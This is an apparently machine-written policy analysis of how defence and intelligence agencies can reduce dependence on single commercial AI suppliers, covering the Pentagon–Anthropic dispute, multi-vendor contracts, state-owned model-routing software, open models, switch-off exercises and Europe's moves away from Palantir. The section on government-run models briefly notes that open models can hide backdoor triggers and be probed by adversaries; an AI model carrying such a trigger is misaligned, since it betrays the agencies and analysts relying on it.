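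A dispute over contract terms doesn't make a model already in use less accurate. An agency can usually keep running the old system during a phase-out, as happened with Claude, because an installed copy works without the supplier's cooperation. But the supplier can end an online service during the dispute.

### Whether dependence alone is enough

Dependence makes other problems worse without being a failure itself. With the same invented numbers, an agency that halts its system to escape dependence loses seven months of value, or 7 in total. If it does so to avoid a 5% chance each year that the system suddenly disappears and leaves the same seven-month gap, the expected loss it avoids is 0.35 a year, so the halt would take 20 years to prevent as much loss as it causes. If the system would always disappear in wartime, when each month is worth 5, the expected loss is 1.75 a year and the halt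 would take four years. This strengthens the case for acting during peacetime, but a phase-out would provide the same protection without the gap.

A halt may not end the dependence either. If the agency replaces its only system with another single system, it will depend on the new supplier in the same way. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee AI, but they do not propose a complete break with commercial technology. They quote Michael, who concludes more broadly from the dispute that the military's rules and policies can't be "in the hands of one private company". That conclusion supports using several companies, or public ownership of some parts, more than it supports halting a system.

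Dependence can justify a phase-out when the agency knows it must leave the system. If its contract ends in three years and the move takes three years, it has no reason to wait for a fault or a dispute before starting. The same is true if the supplier has announced that it will retire the product. Each new workflow lengthens the move, so the agency saves time by starting before it adds more.

The hardest case is an agency that can no longer check its system. Suppose the last linguist who understands the contractors' dialect retires. The model's translations may be excellent, but nobody at the agency can tell, or would notice if they got worse. The agency then can't know whether any of the other grounds for a halt apply. It still shouldn't stop translating immediately, because a possibly wrong translation is usually more useful than none if its readers know that nobody has checked it. But it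 has good reason to stop using the translations as the main basis for a strike until it finds someone who can check them against the recordings.

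## Ways to depend less and keep a halt possible

An agency can reduce its dependence on a system without halting it, either by shortening the time it needs to replace the system or by lengthening the time its missions can continue without it. The missile analysts need about 30 weeks to replace their model: nine to choose a supplier and sign a contract, 13 to install and accredit the new model, and eight to reconnect the workflows, test them and train the staff. Most remedies shorten only one of these stages.

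### Contracts with several suppliers

An agency that signs a second contract in advance saves the weeks of choosing and negotiating. In July 2025, long before its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had deals with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Seven months later, Claude was still the only advanced language model in wide use on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the other three contracts were little help there.

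The Pentagon raised the number of suppliers to eight in May 2026, but faster approval may have helped more. Newer AI companies say it now takes less than three months to get onto secret and top secret networks, compared with 18 months or more before the dispute, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. If the Pentagon reduced delays without cutting checks, this is an improvement, because it can replace any supplier's model sooner, even with one from a company that has no contract yet.

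The eight suppliers also aren't all substitutes for Claude. Oracle, for example, pointed to the ten cloud regions it runs for the US government and its customers, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*. Those regions could host a replacement model, but the Pentagon would still need a model to run on them.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told CNBC that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing" and confirmed that the department was expanding its use of Google's Gemini for classified work, according to Business Today. By October, the military was relying more on OpenAI, according to media reports cited by Toh and Mullins. If one company becomes the new main supplier, the Pentagon will have little practice with the others. A supplier that gets almost no work also has little reason to assign its best engineers.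 An agency can avoid both problems by giving each supplier a regular share of the work, such as a fifth of the translations, but it then has to maintain prompts and tests for every model.

Using more suppliers also gives more people access to secrets. A model installed on a classified network need not send anything back to its developer, but the engineers who adapt it for analysts may see some of the analysts' work. If each supplier needs 30 cleared engineers, eight suppliers bring in 240 people, and a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit any of them. Each supplier's updates are also another way for tampered software to enter the network. An agency can restrict a standby supplier's staff to invented material until they are needed, but the agency will then know less about how the supplier's model handles real intercepts.

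A second supplier gives better protection against withdrawal than against mistakes, because models from different companies often get the same cases wrong.

### Software that lets models be exchanged

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose that companies supply the models while the state owns the software around them. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, which model does which task, when versions change, what limits apply, what the system records, and who gives final approval.

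For the missile analysts, the design would work roughly like this:

1. State-owned software receives the intercepted calls and records where they came from.
2. It chooses a model and sends the request.
3. It converts the model's answer into a standard format.
4. It checks the answer against the agency's own rules, and sends doubtful cases to a more senior reviewer.
5. An analyst reviews the answer, and only an authorised official can turn it into an action.
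6. A log records the model, its version, the prompt and any changes that people made.

The standard format shortens the reconnection stage. In the earlier example, a program that put vehicles on a map needed the date first and the vehicle second. If a new model reverses them, engineers can correct one converter instead of every program that reads the model's answers. The agency can also return to an earlier version after a bad update if it kept a copy.

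Wei and Shu also want each system to have a "degraded mode", a planned way of working when no suitable model is available. They suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. An agency could ask the same question about every system it already runs.

Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it doesn't measure how much time the design would save. It presents a public version of a framework called the "Energetic Paradigm" but withholds the internal methods as trade secrets, which makes the full design hard for other engineers to assess. It also includes control over refusals in its list of things a state should keep. Outside software can add refusals, but it can't remove those a developer trained into the model and can only send the request to a different one.

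Engineers would still have to rewrite the prompts and look for the new model's typical mistakes. Vincent reports that the Pentagon has begun to deploy advanced models tuned for military use. If a supplier has tuned its model for an agency's work, a rival may have to repeat the tuning, which could use up some of the time the standard format saves.

A standard connection also leaves open what the data means. The head of a defence contractor writes in War on the Rocks that open, modular interfaces are essential but not enough, because they don't govern the categories in the data. If a platform has a category for missile carriers but none for mining trucks, every model connected to it may have to put the trucks in the wrong category.

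### Models the government runs itself

An agency that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it while it prepares a replacement. An irrevocable licence can secure the right to do this with a closed model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so the agency can download and run the model without the developer's continuing cooperation.

The Pentagon's May agreements include two companies that work on open models, Nvidia and Reflection, though Reflection had not released one by then, according to TechSpot. Engineers can inspect and modify such models. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement, on undisclosed terms, to use a model from a domestic company, Mistral, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense*.

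An agency that owns a copy of a model still has to provide the chips, the electricity and engineers with security clearances to run it. The NSA and the CIA were short of suitable chips in May 2026, and owning a copy would not have solved the shortage. The copy also becomes outdated unless someone improves it.

An open model can still contain backdoors. Its published parameters don't show what text it learned from, and engineers have no reliable way to find a hidden trigger by reading them. A foreign intelligence service can also download the same model and practise deceiving it indefinitely. Even so, a modest open model could be a useful reserve. If the main model becomes unavailable, the reserve's rough translations will help analysts decide which recordings to give the linguists first.

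### Public ownership of data and platforms

Toh and Mullins trace the Pentagon's dependence to decisions made long before AI. In the Second World War, government planners set the terms on which industry made weapons. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly left development to companies and lost much of its own ability to build and maintain systems. After the Cold War, defence companies merged into a few dominant firms, but costs did not fall.

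They propose rebuilding the government's own AI capacity, mainly its data systems, and accept that this would be inefficient and expensive at first. If an agency owned the links and access rules as well as the images and intercepts, engineers could connect a new platform to them without having to rebuild them from another company's format.

The Pentagon has taken some steps to depend less on a single system, but it has also moved more work onto Palantir's software. Its AI office's Open DAGIR programme is bringing outside companies' tools into a data environment that the government owns, according to Modern War Institute's *Shattering the Software Stovepipes*. But the Army has combined 75 existing contracts into one $10 billion agreement with Palantir. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems and is spreading into logistics, supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven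 is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

Consolidation makes data easier to compare and leaves engineers with fewer connections to maintain. But each system that Maven replaced was a possible fallback. The Pentagon has been adding model suppliers while reducing the number of platforms. If Maven fails, an analyst who works through it loses access to every model connected to it, however many companies supply them.

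Public ownership doesn't prevent failures. The NSA owned the network that stopped working there in 2000. The government would also have to recruit and keep engineers whom AI companies want to hire. And an agency that owned its whole AI system would have no supplier to object if its leaders misused it.

### Exercises with the system switched off

A manual fallback doesn't shorten the time to replace a system. It lengthens the downtime an agency can tolerate, because people can do the most urgent work until the successor is ready. They need practice to stay able to do it. An agency could run an exercise in four steps:

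1. A team lists its urgent tasks and decides who will do each one by hand.
2. Administrators block the team's access for an afternoon, and in a later exercise for a week. They leave the system running so that they can restore access at once in an emergency.
3. An observer records what was late, wrong or left undone.
4. Afterwards, the system processes the same material, and a linguist checks the cases where its results differ from the team's.

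The last step can also expose the system's mistakes. Over several exercises, the agency would measure its tolerable downtime and the system's value, which it would otherwise have to guess when deciding whether to halt the system.

Working without the system occasionally need not reduce output much. Suppose a linguist gets through ten times as much material with the system as without it. If she works without it one day in 20, her total output falls by 4.5%. The agency also has to employ enough linguists to make the fallback work. If it had planned to let some of them go, keeping them will cost more than the lost output.

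Exercises can't make staff fast enough to do everything without the system, so staff also have to practise choosing what to ignore. Exercises can make an agency overconfident. A team that gives up the system during a quiet week can get help from colleagues who still have it, but in a real halt everyone loses it at once, so some exercises should cover the whole office.

Armed forces have another reason to prepare for this. A French military source quoted by Boursorama expects units to lose their connections often, partly because of jamming. France's planned military data system, Arcadia, will therefore include small servers that can work on their own in command posts, ships and vehicles.

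### One agency applies the remedies

All the figures in this example are invented. At first, the missile analysts need 30 weeks to replace their model and can tolerate one week without it. Their agency then adds one remedy at a time.

| Remedy added | Weeks to replace the model | Tolerable downtime in weeks | Weeks beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| Contract with a second supplier | 21 | 1 | 20 |
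| Second model installed and accredited in advance | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Standard format, with prompts and tests ready for both models | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Small open model for urgent translations | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| First switch-off exercise, which reveals faults | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Repairs and regular practice | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The second contract alone leaves the analysts with a gap 20 weeks longer than they can tolerate. Installing the second model in advance saves the most time, but the agency has to pay to host a model it hardly uses. Even after the agency adds the open model, the exercise shows that switching takes three weeks because one program still requires the old model's format. The earlier estimate, which suggested that the agency had ended its dependence, was too optimistic.

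Suppose the remedies cost $3 million a year and the agency has a 5% chance each year of suddenly losing its model. If the remedies remove a 29-week gap, they avoid an average of 1.45 weeks beyond the limit each year. They are worth buying if avoiding one such week is worth more than about $2.1 million. An agency watching a missile site may value a week that highly, but an office that translates old newspapers probably won't.

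The result also depends on there being no crisis. If a crisis cut the tolerable downtime to a day, a two-week switch would be too slow. The second model would already have to be handling the same requests as the first, which could roughly double the computing bill.

None of this helps if the platform fails. Suppose the platform takes 60 weeks to replace, and the agency cuts that to 35 by keeping its data, links and access rules in a form that other platforms can read. Even if its staff could also manage without the platform for four weeks, there would be a gap of 31 weeks. The agency can now halt its model at short notice, but it would still have to phase out its platform.

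### Europe's attempts to replace Palantir

France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, has spent years trying to leave Palantir's Gotham, a foreign platform it chose in late 2016, after the 2015 terrorist attacks had exposed how slowly French services combined information from separate systems. No French company offered an equivalent, according to Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026). Gotham was supposed to be a stopgap until one did, according to Laurence's *Pourquoi la DGSI choisit ChapsVision pour remplacer Palantir*. The DGSI has since renewed the contract three times, and it now runs until 2028, Cryptoast's *Le français ChapsVision remplace Palantir pour nos services de renseignement* (2026) reports.

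On 16 June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the French company ChapsVision would replace Palantir at the DGSI (Euronews, *French security service to replace Palantir with domestic firm*, 2026). This was four days after the US government's export order to Anthropic. The selection was already under way when the DGSI last renewed Palantir's contract, about six months before the announcement, so the order didn't start the search, though it may have affected how the government presented the decision.

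Palantir replied that its contract remained fully in force. Lecornu's office then said the DGSI would keep Palantir's tools until it could integrate ChapsVision's, to avoid a gap in its capabilities, according to Mediafax's *Lovitura Europei pentru SUA*. The two systems will run in parallel for a time, and moving the data is slowing the switch, according to ITnews' *Франция пытается заменить Palantir на национальное решение в сфере разведданных*, citing Intelligence Online.

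At the end of August, Journal du Net expected ChapsVision's platform, Argonos, to reach the DGSI's computers within months, but Intelligence Online's *Palantir vs. French PM* (2026) estimates that the new system will take months or perhaps years to work fully. In early December there was still no public sign that the DGSI had stopped using Palantir. The long overlap is expensive, but it lets analysts compare the two systems and keep the old one as a fallback.

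Argonos may become another central platform. It combines call recordings, satellite images, live video, emails and phone data, then links people and events that seem unrelated. France has chosen it for several ministries and the DGSI. This protects them from a decision in Washington, but a serious fault could affect all of them at once. ChapsVision, which makes Argonos, could also withdraw. Laurence reports that the company's independent ethics committee can block contracts and interrupt projects already under way.

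Other European governments are at earlier stages. Intelligence Online reports that Germany's domestic intelligence service has signed a contract with ChapsVision. The German armed forces want an AI data platform from 2027 and have not shortlisted Palantir, according to CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*, a Reuters report from November 2026. A person familiar with the plans said the candidates could provide about 80% of what is needed within a year. Whether that is enough depends on what the other 20% contains. The Netherlands, which uses some Palantir software, wants a European alternative within two years.

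France plans to use several suppliers for Arcadia. The deputy head of its procurement agency told Reuters that a version would be ready for use in the field by mid-2027. Boursorama reports that deployment will start in late 2027 with basic services such as messaging and file sharing. The two dates may refer to different stages, but a fully working rival to Maven is likely to arrive later than both.

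Palantir argues that Europe is taking a risk by waiting for alternatives. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, considers it reckless of European officials to move away from US suppliers, according to *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026). The company also says that it can't block customers' access to copies of its software that they run locally, according to *Helsing setzt auf europäische Militär-KI* (finanzen.at, 2026). An American order could still stop updates and support.

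Palantir has a commercial interest in this argument, but some European officials agree that no local product yet matches its scale and experience. NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters that he had not yet found anything that combined such varied data as flexibly. In June, NATO declared its version of Maven ready for routine use across the alliance.

A German brigade with a German platform would still need to exchange data with a NATO headquarters that uses Palantir's. The head of the German army, Christian Freuding, has raised this problem, saying that "we always fight in alliances". Wei and Shu suggest that allies agree on common formats for recording where data came from, what rules apply to it and who approved its use, instead of all buying the same model. Each country could then replace its own system and still exchange data with the others, if Palantir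 and its rivals all supported those formats.
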